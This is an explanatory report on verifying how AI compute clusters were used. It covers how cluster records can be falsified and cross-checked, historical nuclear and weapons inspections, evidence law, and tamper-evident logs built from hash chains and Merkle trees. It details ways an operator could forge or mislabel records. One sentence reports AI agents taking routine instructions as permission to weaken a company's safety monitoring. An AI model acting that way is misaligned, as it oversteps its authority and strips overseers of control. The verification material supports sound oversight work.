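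Sometimes the inspector can only query a suspect model, for example because a foreign company offers it online. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can be enough to link the model to its ancestor. Models remember recent training data better than older data, so a descendant keeps a faint trace of the order in which its ancestor saw its examples. The tests covered more than 40 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model showing such a strong trace was at most about one in 100 million. The inspector needs the ancestor's training examples in their original order, so a developer that has discarded that order can't trace copies of its model this way.

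## How easily can these records be altered or made up afterward?

Changing one of these records is usually easy, because somebody at the operator needs the power to change it for ordinary work. Administrators delete old entries to save space, correct wrong ones and move data between machines. Records can go wrong in five ways:

- *Omission.* Something that happened is missing, because nobody recorded it, somebody deleted it or the operator didn't hand it over.
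- *Mislabeling at the time.* A user attaches a false description when the work starts, such as "customer inference" for a training job.
- *Later editing.* Somebody changes a genuine entry after the event.
- *Backfilling.* Somebody writes entries after the event and presents them as if they dated from the time.
- *False readings at the source.* A sensor, counter or clock supplies a wrong value, and the software stores it as received.

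Omission makes a record incomplete, while mislabeling and false readings make it inaccurate but leave it authentic.

### Who has the power to do it

| Fault | Job history | Cloud invoice | Telemetry | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Scheduler administrator | Provider; a customer can withhold an account's bills | Chip owner | File owner |
| Mislabeling | User who submits the job | Customer, through tags | Whoever links readings to jobs | File owner |
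| Later editing | Scheduler administrator for some fields, database administrator for all | Provider; a customer can alter only its own copy | Whoever runs the archive | File owner |
| Backfilling | Anyone who can load archives or write to the database | Provider | Whoever runs the archive | File owner |
| False readings | Whoever controls the servers and their clocks | Provider, which runs the meter | Chip owner | Whoever wrote the training program |

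Slurm's own tools let an administrator change only eight fields in a job's stored entry, according to SchedMD. Most hold comments, labels or other free text, but one records "trackable resources", which can include the number of GPUs. An administrator could therefore make a 6,000-chip job look like a 600-chip one. These tools can't change the job's list of servers, though, so the entry would still name 750 eight-chip machines, and an inspector who compared the server list with the GPU count would see the mismatch.

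The end time isn't on the list either, but the built-in repair for stuck jobs resets it. The repair also recalculates Slurm's usage totals, so they would agree with the shortened entry, but the power readings would not. A project's coordinator, a user with some management rights, can also reassign jobs to another account, so the account shown may not be the one first charged.

These limits apply only to people working through Slurm's tools. The scheduler normally keeps its history in a MySQL or MariaDB database, and whoever administers that database can change any field of any entry. Some clusters have even weaker controls. The accounting guide that Debian distributes describes setups in which Slurm writes job records to a plain text file or directly to a database. In the second case, ordinary users' commands need the database password.

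An inspector can ask for Slurm's list of past transactions, which should show changes people made with Slurm's own tools, and for its list of deleted accounts. Slurm marks an account as deleted instead of erasing it, unless the account was less than a day old and had run nothing. Both lists are stored in the same database as the job records, so they are little help in detecting direct edits to that database. Copies kept elsewhere are a better check, such as the job-completion log that Slurm can write to a text file, or the backups that many sites make.

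Slurm can save old entries to a file when it purges them from its database, and can load them back in later. Slurm doesn't control who can edit that file, so the reloaded entries can be trusted only as far as the file was kept secure. Comparing them with backups or monthly usage reports from before the purge would show whether they had changed.

Invoices are easier for the provider to falsify than for the customer. If a customer alters its downloaded copy, requesting the same bill from the provider would immediately expose the change. If the provider changes the original, comparing it with customers' copies can reveal the change. Neither check works for charges between two divisions of one company.

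The chip owner controls nearly all telemetry. It can switch collection off, delete the archive, or run modified software that reports whatever the owner chooses. It can also make an outside sensor unreliable by supplying contaminated reference recordings, as Kimpson's tests showed. The electricity meter provides an independent check, but only on total power.

The owner of a checkpoint file can usually set its modification date without special rights. Many file systems also record when a file's details last changed, which is harder to set, but copying the file or resetting the machine's clock makes that date unreliable too. The job history is a better guide to when a checkpoint was made.

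Software can also have this kind of access. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Gaps with an innocent explanation

Routine deletion destroys a lot of evidence. Huang (2023), in *not enough job data stored in slurm database*, asked Slurm's support staff why a university cluster's older jobs had disappeared. Slurm was set to delete job entries after twelve months and job steps and server events after one month, with archiving off. The support staff replied that they couldn't recover anything unless the university had a backup.

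On a cluster with those settings, all the job entries for the disputed sixty days would survive, but the server events from the first month would be gone. Those events include records of servers breaking down or leaving service, which an honest operator would need to explain why its jobs stopped and restarted.

Crashes can make genuine records look backfilled. If Slurm's database stops responding, the scheduler caches new entries and sends them when the database returns, so they arrive well after the events they describe.

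Migrations cause similar trouble. When a company moves its files to a new storage system, the copies may all take the date of the move. When it replaces Slurm with Kubernetes, the old job history may stay on a server that somebody later switches off.

Wrong clocks can produce impossible sequences, such as a job that ends before it starts. A wrong clock shifts every entry from that machine, often by about the same amount. An inspector can therefore correct for it using an event with a known time, such as a power cut. Editing the times of one job, by contrast, doesn't shift the neighboring entries.

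Accidental data loss rarely affects only particular jobs, so one test is whether the gaps are selective. If the history is complete for the 4,000 chips doing approved work and blank for the other 6,000, a database crash is a poor explanation when both groups report to the same database. It is a better one if the 6,000 had their own scheduler and database.

### Copied measurements at Sellafield

One well-documented falsification of operating records happened at British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company that made fuel pellets from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides at Sellafield in England. POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a briefing for the UK Parliament from April 2000, describes the quality checks. A laser gauge measured each pellet's diameter at three points. Workers then measured about 5 percent of the accepted pellets by hand, an extra check the customer had specified,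 and typed the results into a spreadsheet.

*The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry* reports that some workers at a nuclear fuel plant copied figures from earlier spreadsheets instead of recording new ones, then changed the lot and batch numbers so that each sheet looked genuine. Four of the plant's five shifts had some involvement with the suspect data.

Nobody could have found the falsified data by reading one spreadsheet, because its numbers were plausible. On August 20, 1999, a member of the plant's quality control team noticed that the figures for successive lots resembled each other. Two weeks later, one worker admitted falsifying data and another said he knew about it. BNFL told the safety regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, on September 10, the same day a newspaper told the company it planned to publish the story.

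Early counts of the falsified records were too low. The Independent reported that BNFL first put the number of falsified lots at 11 and then at 22. In November the inspectorate told the Japanese embassy that two fuel assemblies already in Japan had suspect data, and by mid-December the number had risen to four.

Greenpeace's *Eight key issues which the NII report on Japanese MOX fuel* (2000) reports that two Japanese campaign groups analyzed the released measurements and concluded that workers had probably also slightly altered measurements to fit the specification. Some of the patterns had less than a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in honest data. This suggests falsification, but about one in a thousand comparisons of honest data would look equally odd, and Greenpeace, which opposed the fuel, doesn't say how many comparisons were made. Still, releasing the raw data let outsiders run tests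 whose results the inspectorate would have to address.

The falsification took very little skill. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the inspectorate found the workers' motive unclear, but concluded that boredom, an awkwardly designed plant and easily manipulated logging software had all contributed. Inspectors of AI clusters should expect some similar false entries from bored staff who aren't hiding anything.

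The false records for the German fuel began with a computer error that destroyed the manual measurements for that batch. The next shift copied earlier data to fill the gap. Nobody suggested that the fuel was unsafe, yet the German utility shut down its reactor and replaced the fuel rods. If the workers had reported the loss, the utility would have had a gap in the records with a known cause instead of false data.

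The inspectorate still judged the fuel safe because the laser gauge had checked the diameters separately. The energy minister also told Parliament that the automated checks had covered every pellet (Hansard, 2000). Greenpeace objected that the automated and manual checks weren't interchangeable, because seven lots had passed the first and then failed the second.

An operator that needs telemetry for work that never happened could reuse genuine readings from a week when its chips were serving customers. An inspector should therefore search the archive for repeated stretches. Power and temperature vary slightly all the time, so long runs of readings from thousands of busy chips shouldn't match digit for digit.

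### Why a consistent set costs more

The Sellafield workers had to fake only one kind of record. Records on an AI cluster overlap, since one training run leaves traces in the job history, the electricity meter, the repair log and the storage system. An inspector can check whether these agree:

| Records compared | What should hold | Innocent reasons for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Job hours and capacity | On each server, job time, unallocated time and repair time add up to the length of the period | Purged or dropped entries; jobs that share a server |
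| Job hours and energy | Metered energy matches busy chip-hours at busy power, plus idle chip-hours at idle power, plus cooling and other equipment | Jobs that hold chips without using them |
| Restarts and hardware fault tickets | When a large job stops because of a hardware fault, a ticket names one of its servers at about that time | Faults that clear after a reboot |
| Checkpoint sizes and storage use | Storage holds at least the listed checkpoints, at their full size | Compression; files moved elsewhere |

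Suppose the operator used the 6,000 chips for a forbidden training run for twenty of the sixty days and served customers for the rest. The run used 2.88 million GPU-hours, a third of the total. If an administrator deletes it from the job history, the remaining job hours fall short of capacity by that amount.

Energy records could contradict an operator's claim that the chips were idle for those twenty days. If an H100 averages 600 watts when busy and 80 when idle (round figures for illustration), the 6,000 chips alone would have drawn about 1,500 megawatt-hours more than if they had been idle, which is over a quarter of what they would use in sixty days of constant work. Energy use is good evidence of whether chips were busy, though poor evidence of how many operations they performed.

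So the operator has to invent jobs to fill the gap. These jobs can't overlap with real ones on the same servers, and they need telemetry. Nine counters read once a minute on 6,000 chips for twenty days make about 1.6 billion readings. Software can easily generate that many numbers, but making them consistent with other records is harder. For example, a chip that a technician replaced on day 12 should stop reporting that day, and the power readings should add up to the utility's meter reading. One inconsistency can expose the whole set, and the operator doesn't know which details the inspector will check.

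Mislabeling a job when it runs is much easier than altering its records afterward. If the user had named the training run "customer inference" when it began, the job hours would match capacity and the energy use would match the job hours, with no forgery. Those two comparisons test only how long the chips worked, so they would miss the false label. An operator that plans its deception in advance will therefore prefer mislabeling, while one that has to respond to an unexpected question can only edit or backfill records. Inspectors can make editing and backfilling harder by asking for copies of the records quickly.

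The other two comparisons are more useful against a false label. A broken server stops a whole training run but only one copy of a customer service. If 700 servers stopped in the same minute and a ticket shows that just one had broken, that would be evidence against an operator's claim that they were all answering separate customers. Many jobs stop for reasons unrelated to hardware, so an inspector should concentrate on the largest ones, where hardware faults matter most.

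Storage records can reveal checkpoints that have since been deleted. Saving a 70-billion-parameter model every hour for twenty days means writing about 400 terabytes, even if the team keeps only the last few files. A storage system that counts the data it receives would show that volume, which is far more than most customer-facing services need to save. The operator could say that it was storing training data or customers' files, but it should be able to produce them.

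### When one party holds every source

All four comparisons are weaker evidence if the operator controls both of the records being compared. The operator runs the scheduler, collects the telemetry, writes the repair tickets and owns the storage, so a patient forger could simulate sixty days of customer service and generate every record from that simulation so that they all agreed.

Prosecutors in New York have alleged something similar with hardware. The U.S. Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, summarizes an indictment over servers with restricted chips. It alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, and that many of them went on to China without a license.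 The defendants and the Southeast Asian company's executives allegedly prepared false documents naming that company as the end user.

The manufacturer's compliance team also wanted to see the machines, so, according to the indictment, the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. The press release includes photographs of some at a warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates to December. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker allegedly using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes.

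That defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant.

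If the allegations are right, the same people arranged both the paperwork and the equipment on the shelves, so an inspector who compared stickers with purchase orders could have found a perfect match. Switching on a few servers and running a calculation on them would have exposed the replicas, because the result would have depended on hardware the defendants no longer had.

The case also matters for AI clusters because every comparison with capacity starts from a count of chips. If some of the 10,000 declared chips were dummies, the operator could invent idle time for them while the real chips trained a model elsewhere. Only the site's power draw would contradict the false records, and only if the operator claimed that the missing chips were busy.

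Agreement among the records is stronger evidence of honesty when outsiders hold several of them. Suppose an honest operator's records would agree, apart from small errors, 95 percent of the time, and an inspector starts with even odds that the operator is honest. If outsiders held several of the records, perhaps only 5 percent of forgers could make them agree that well, and agreement would raise the inspector's confidence to 95 percent. If the operator held all the records, perhaps 60 percent of forgers could do it, and agreement would raise the inspector's confidence only to about 61 percent. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

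The most valuable records are therefore those that outsiders keep for their own purposes. The utility has electricity readings, cloud providers have their bills, chip suppliers should have records of warranty replacements, and paying customers have invoices for the service they used. One of these can be stronger evidence than a large archive from the operator's own systems, unless the outsider is also part of the scheme, as the company in Southeast Asia allegedly was.

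Perfect agreement can be a warning sign, because genuine records have gaps, as Alibaba's did. If the operator of the 6,000 chips produced sixty days of records with no lost entries, unexplained restarts or clock errors, an inspector would have good reason to ask whether it wrote them afterward.

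## How have inspectors and courts weighed operating records?

In the 1990s, nuclear and biological weapons inspectors used operating records to judge the accounts that South Africa, North Korea and Iraq gave of their past activities, with very different results. The deciding evidence was usually something the state hadn't written itself.

### The rule that nuclear plants keep books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, signs a safeguards agreement with nearly every state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons. The model text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, usually cited as INFCIRC/153. Under it, a state must arrange for its plants to keep two kinds of records for at least five years:

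- *Accounting records* list every change in the stock of nuclear material, the measurements behind the stock figures, and every correction.
- *Operating records* hold the plant data behind those changes, instrument calibrations, the steps staff took in each stocktaking, and what they did to find the cause of any loss.

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) puts the five-year duty on the plant's licensee. Inspectors may examine the records, check that the state's reports match them, test the instruments and measure the material themselves. For each area of a plant they then calculate:

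material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's accounts and the amount measured there is rarely zero, even when none has been diverted, because material sticks in pipes and instruments have errors. The IAEA therefore states the difference with limits of accuracy. An AI cluster's job history resembles the plant's accounting records, and its telemetry and repair tickets resemble the plant's operating records, but no treaty requires anyone to keep the cluster's records.

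### South Africa: fifteen years of plant records

South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991 and declared its stocks of enriched uranium. Inspectors could weigh the declared uranium, but that couldn't show whether any had been left out. To check, they needed to know how much highly enriched (weapons-usable) uranium a pilot plant had made between 1978 and 1989.

According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the state's Atomic Energy Corporation first offered the plant's operating records. The inspectors judged those insufficient, and the corporation added accounting records, import figures, its own estimates of losses, and the plant's electricity use since 1980. Many of the files went back to the mid-1970s. If the corporation had kept only the five years of records the rule requires, most of the plant's history would have been lost.

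The inspectors checked random samples of the archive for consistency, then studied the periods when output had risen or fallen. A genuine change in output should appear in several records, such as those of electricity use, equipment availability, and uranium going in and out. On an AI cluster, the equivalent periods would be outages and sudden reassignments.

The records agreed with one another and with the declared output, but the uranium itself didn't quite add up. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Enrichment concentrates it in a small product and leaves a much larger amount of depleted uranium:

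uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

If the depleted uranium still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 (a round figure for illustration), producing each kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium leaves about 217 kilograms of depleted uranium. An error of 0.01 percentage points in measuring that 0.3 percent would put the plant's accounts off by about 22 grams of uranium-235 per kilogram of product, or 2.4 percent of the uranium-235 in the product. The South African plant had measured its product carefully but had no formal program for checking measurements of depleted uranium, which its managers thought nearly worthless. The inspectors suggested that this might explain the discrepancy.

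The inspectors made four more visits and examined many thousands of records, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. In the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they reported that the discrepancy had shrunk to a size normal for such old data. They also worked out how much the plant could have produced and found it consistent with the declaration, but they said only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the figures matched.

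South Africa could have forged the files, so the inspectors also checked for forgery. They gave samples of the paper to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which all arrived at the right dates, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. One inspector never doubted the files, because the people who kept them had personal quirks that seemed impossible to fake. Neither check carries over well to a computer log, which has no paper or ink to test, and a language model can now imitate the quirks in engineers' typed comments.

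The records showed how much uranium the plant had made but not why. In 1992 the IAEA found no evidence that South Africa's list of sites and material was incomplete. Its inspectors had visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear testing. The range had two shafts dug for underground tests, which South Africa had abandoned in 1977. In March 1993 President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. According to the Belfer Center, the 1991 inventory did not mention the weapons program. The quantities did hint at it, since one inspector recalls that the country had far too much highly enriched uranium for it all to be research reactor fuel.

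South African President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of the nuclear weapons program's documents on March 17, 1993, and officials finished on March 23, the day before he disclosed the program to Parliament. Inspectors could still match surviving log books to the serial numbers on leftover components. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program, because staff had considered it ordinary metal.

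Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, draws six lessons in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, the first of which is not to destroy evidence before a thorough analysis. Yet the IAEA's own team recommended destroying the remaining weapons records after three months, because they could help somebody build a bomb. An AI inspector could face the same conflict over checkpoints of a forbidden model, which would be both the best evidence and what the treaty was meant to eliminate.

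### North Korea: samples without records, then records without samples

North Korea's agreement took effect in April 1992. According to IPPNW (2023), an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, the country declared that it had removed damaged fuel rods from its reactor in 1989, reprocessed them (chemically separated their plutonium) in March 1990, and obtained only grams.

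Inspectors sampled plutonium and waste that North Korea said came from one reprocessing campaign. If so, the samples should have matched each other and the declared history of the fuel. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that they did not match each other or the declared history.

Plutonium samples can even reveal when somebody separated them. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium, which restarts the clock:

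americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485t) − 1

Here t is the number of years since separation. The ratio is about 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. An operator who writes a false date in a log can't change this ratio to match it without processing the plutonium again.

The IAEA asked for operating records and for access to two sites it believed were connected with nuclear waste. North Korea provided no adequate documents. It let officials see only the visible part of one building, which it called military, and refused further visits. It also objected to the IAEA's use of intelligence from another country. The agency replied that it couldn't ignore the information because its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration. In April 1993 its board found North Korea in non-compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic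 People's Republic* (1993) shows that talks had made no progress by September.

The samples proved that the declaration was wrong but didn't show what had actually happened. The IAEA said the waste indicated undeclared plutonium, though it couldn't tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

On May 8, 2008, during talks on ending its nuclear program, North Korea gave American diplomats about 18,000 pages of records on the reactor and the reprocessing plant, according to the State Department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008). The Washington Times (2008) reported 18,822 pages and said the set looked complete to the envoy who collected it. According to the Arms Control Association, the records include daily logs, production notes and receipts going back to 1986.

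These pages could help test North Korea's declared total of 30 kilograms of separated plutonium, which officials gave to the American nuclear scientist Hecker (2008). That total included plutonium from fuel reprocessed after the country expelled inspectors in 2002, so it can't be compared directly with the grams declared in 1992.

Inspectors needed to check even a complete set of logs against physical evidence. Scientists have proposed measuring trace elements in the reactor's graphite core. Neutrons change these elements, so the measurements would give a rough total of the plutonium the reactor has ever made. Nobody took them. The talks stalled in December 2008 over how to verify the declaration, including whether inspectors could take samples, and North Korea expelled inspectors again in April 2009.

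The paper the logs were written on also provided physical evidence. The Washington Post reported in June 2008 that American scientists had found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages of North Korea's logs, at a time when the country denied having an enrichment program. The traces didn't show where the uranium came from, but they were evidence separate from anything written in the logs.

### Iraq: how much growth medium does a hospital need?

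In Iraq, the most useful records belonged to foreign companies. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told the United Nations commission searching for the country's biological and chemical weapons that its biological work had been small. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID)*, Iraq admitted that in 1988 its procurement agency had imported very large quantities of growth medium, the nutrient mixture on which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories, which use it to diagnose infections.

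The commission found the types, quantities and packaging grossly out of proportion to that need. Hospitals normally buy the medium in packs of a kilogram or less, because it spoils quickly once opened, but Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq said its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported that the whereabouts of 17 tonnes were in question, which would have lasted the hospitals at least 85 years at that rate.

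Former suppliers had told the commission about the purchases and about equipment suited to making biological agents in bulk. In May and June 1995, the commission asked Iraq to clarify this evidence (UN, 2003). Iraq began to admit an offensive program in July, and in October the UN (1995) reported that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations.

The suppliers' records didn't directly show what the goods were for. UNMOVIC, the commission's successor, counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq's weapons programs and found that many hadn't known how their goods would be used. Inspectors challenged Iraq's claim of hospital use by comparing the amount delivered with the amount hospitals needed. An inspector could apply the same kind of test to an AI cluster by comparing the tokens billed by the operator's customer service with the GPU-hours in dispute. If the service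 had only a few thousand users, its needs would fall short of those GPU-hours in much the same way that hospital needs fell short of Iraq's deliveries.

The discrepancy in Iraq's growth medium was good evidence in 1995 that the hospital story was false, but it was poor evidence in 2003 of what Iraq still had. The Commonwealth Institute lists about 2,160 kilograms of medium whose use, destruction or loss inspectors never verified. The American and British governments treated gaps like this one as signs of hidden weapons before they invaded in 2003, and American investigators afterward found no stockpile.

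### What courts accept

Inspectors can give a record whatever weight they think it deserves. American courts first decide whether a jury may see it. The rule against hearsay generally stops a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it states is true, because nobody can cross-examine the writer. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for business records if:

1. Somebody with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time.
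2. The business kept the record in the course of a regular activity.
3. Making such records was the business's regular practice.

A records custodian or other qualified person must testify or certify that this is so. The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source, or the way the business made it, was untrustworthy. The rule rests on the idea that a company has good reason to keep accurate payroll and billing records, because it depends on them.

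The Supreme Court limited what counts as a business record in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). After a fatal collision at a railroad crossing, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad official, and he died before the trial. The railroad said it routinely took such statements, but the court refused to admit this one because its "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading." Statements that a company prepares for its own defense don't become business records just because it prepares them after every accident.

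Applied to an AI cluster, these principles would probably work out as follows:

| What the operator offers | Likely treatment in an American court |
|---|---|
| Job history exported from the scheduler's database | Qualifies if the entries date from the time of the jobs, even if somebody printed them out for the case |
| A cloud provider's bills | Qualify, but a tag typed by the customer proves little about what the customer did |
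| An account of the 6,000 chips written after the inspector asked | Runs into *Palmer v. Hoffman* |
| Job entries rebuilt from memory months later | Fail the requirement that somebody made the record at or near the time |
| Power and utilization readings | Usually not hearsay, since no person made a statement, but the operator must show that the system produces accurate readings |

The hearsay rule is much less of an obstacle when an opponent uses a company's own records against it. A court could therefore accept an admission in the operator's logs as evidence even if the operator couldn't use the same logs in its own favor.

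Routinely falsified records can still meet the three conditions. At Sellafield, workers copied old pellet measurements into spreadsheets at about the right time, as part of their regular job. Those spreadsheets would have met the conditions, and the other side would have had to show that they were untrustworthy.

A party must also authenticate a record, which means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. For electronic records, Rule 901 lets a party do this by describing the system and showing that it gives accurate results. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. The same rule allows written certification of copied data, which experts usually check by comparing hashes computed from the original and the copy. Matching hashes show that the copy is the same as the file that was collected,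 but not whether someone changed the file before then.

Courts often accept fairly modest evidence that computer records are reliable, but *In re Vinhnee* (2005) shows how an operator could fail to prove it. American Express tried to prove a credit card debt in a bankruptcy case from its computer records. It lost, even though the cardholder did not appear at the trial, because its witness knew too little about the hardware and software to establish that the records were reliable. The appeal panel considered it important to know who could get into the database, how the system logged changes, and how the company handled backups and audits. An operator that used Slurm would have to answer the same questions about a database whose administrator can change any field.

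Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a court may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the company should have preserved them and meant to keep them from its opponent. If a cluster's telemetry expired after 15 days under a default setting, before anyone had raised a question, the operator would almost certainly avoid that presumption.

Inspectors can act without proof of a violation. The IAEA's board sent North Korea's case to the Security Council on the grounds that the agency could not verify that no plutonium had been diverted to weapons.

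### Why chip time is harder to check than uranium

The uranium that South Africa enriched in 1978 still existed in 1992, as did most of the depleted uranium left over from it. Computation leaves no comparable material behind, because the heat disperses and the next program overwrites the chip's memory. Some hardware keeps running totals, such as the amount of data ever written to a solid-state drive, but these don't show what the work was or when it happened.

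Chip time also has to balance, and a cluster's capacity is simple to calculate, whereas the inspectors in South Africa had to reconstruct the plant's capacity from years of operating data. But a uranium balance tracks a particular isotope, and describing weapons-grade uranium as reactor fuel doesn't change how much uranium-235 it contains. A balance of chip time tracks nothing comparable, so it doesn't detect a false label on a job.

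Reprocessing spent nuclear fuel always creates radioactive waste, and in North Korea that waste contradicted the country's declaration. AI training leaves mostly files, which an operator can delete or move. A surviving model is the closest equivalent to a nuclear sample, because an inspector can test whether it was derived from another model and rerun part of its recorded training.

Even with few records, inspectors in South Africa could have weighed and analyzed the uranium. If the records of the 6,000 chips are gone, an inspector may have little left except an electricity bill and whatever records customers kept.

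## How can records be made tamper-evident, and what does that leave unproved?

Inspectors could rely more on a cluster's records if the operator secured each record when creating it, so that any later change would show. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, compare this with a scientist's notebook, which has numbered, sewn-in pages that are hard to add or remove without leaving marks, and which a notary can stamp regularly. A digital file has neither protection, so they proposed time-stamping the data itself instead of the medium that holds it.

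### Hashes and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, a one-character change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. If an operator gives an inspector the hash of its job history on Monday and the history itself on Friday, the inspector can hash the history and check whether it has changed since Monday. A hash used this way is called a commitment because it fixes the content without revealing it.

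A hash keeps a log entry secret only if the entry is hard to guess. Suppose an inspector knows everything about a job entry except its starting second and which of 750 servers it used. Over sixty days there are about 3.9 billion possibilities. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes that a specialized chip can compute at most 200 trillion hashes a second. At that speed, the chip could try every possibility in about 20 microseconds. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and to reveal that number only along with the entry.

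A failing disk that flips one bit also causes a hash mismatch, which looks the same as one caused by a forger. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, that cheats could blame mismatches on malfunctions, while inspectors who treat every bug as a violation would soon wreck an agreement. He wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

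A job history grows all day, so one hash of a finished file isn't enough. In a hash chain, each new hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n)

H is the hash function. If somebody changes entry 5 of a thousand, hash 5 and every hash after it change, so the last hash commits the operator to the whole history, in order.

But the operator can also recalculate the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents' actions that took about 48 microseconds to log and chain each event. At that speed, an operator could rewrite a history of a million entries in under a minute, and the new chain would be internally consistent. The rewrite would be detectable only to an inspector who already held one of the original chain's later hashes.

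Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a way to protect a log on a machine that an intruder might take over. The machine uses a secret key to authenticate each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. Because the hash can't be reversed, an intruder can't recover earlier keys or forge earlier entries. A trusted computer elsewhere holds the first key and can check the log. The method can't protect entries written after the takeover, and it can detect deletion but not prevent it.

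An operator is harder to guard against than an intruder because it controls the machine from the start and can keep a copy of the first key. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that nobody ever trusts the log's keeper and that outside auditors regularly demand proof of good behavior.

### Four job records in a Merkle tree

Chains are slow to check, because linking an old entry to the latest hash means going through everything in between. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach calculate that this takes about 800 megabytes of data. Their own design needs about 3 kilobytes. It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. Suppose four jobs finished on the disputed chips by day 16:

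| Record | Account | Servers | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Service | 200 | 1–9 |
| J2 | Service | 250 | 1–11 |
| J3 | Research | 300 | 1–12 |
| J4 | Service | 200 | 10–16 |

The operator builds the tree in three steps:

1. It hashes each record, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes the results in pairs: g = H(a, b) and h = H(c, d).
3. It hashes those two together: root = H(g, h).

The operator sends the root to the inspector that evening. Months later, the operator claims that J3 was customer service too. To check, the inspector needs only J3 and the hashes d and g. Hashing J3 gives c, combining c with d gives h, and combining g with h gives the root. If the operator has changed "Research" to "Service", the result won't match the root from day 16. The operator can't choose a different d or g to make it match, because that would require finding two inputs with the same hash. The inspector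 doesn't see the other three records.

Certificate Transparency uses the same structure for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Its standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, also requires different markers on records and pairs of hashes before hashing, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records and adds one hash to the proof. Four records need two hashes, eight need three, and a million need 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Those 20 hashes total 640 bytes. A history the size of Alibaba's, with 14 million jobs, would need 24 hashes.

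The inspector also needs to know that today's log contains all of yesterday's. Suppose three more jobs finish on day 17, with hashes e, f and j. The operator computes i = H(e, f), then l = H(i, j), and the new root is H(old root, l). To prove that it only added records, the operator sends l. The inspector hashes the old root with l and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had altered J3 overnight, it could not find a value of l that passes this check.

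The proof is this short because four is a power of two. A proof from three records to seven takes four hashes, and one for a log of a million entries takes at most 21.

In Crosby and Wallach's design, each node in the tree can also store a value calculated from the records below it, such as the largest value among them. If that value were the sum of GPU-hours, the root would commit the operator to a total that the inspector could compare with the 8.64 million available, without seeing any individual job.

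### Sending the root away on schedule

If no outsider holds the root, the operator can alter records and rebuild a tree as easily as a chain. Once an outsider has the root, the operator can't change any record under it without detection, but can still edit newer records until the next root is delivered. With daily deliveries, the roots for the whole disputed period would total 1,920 bytes.

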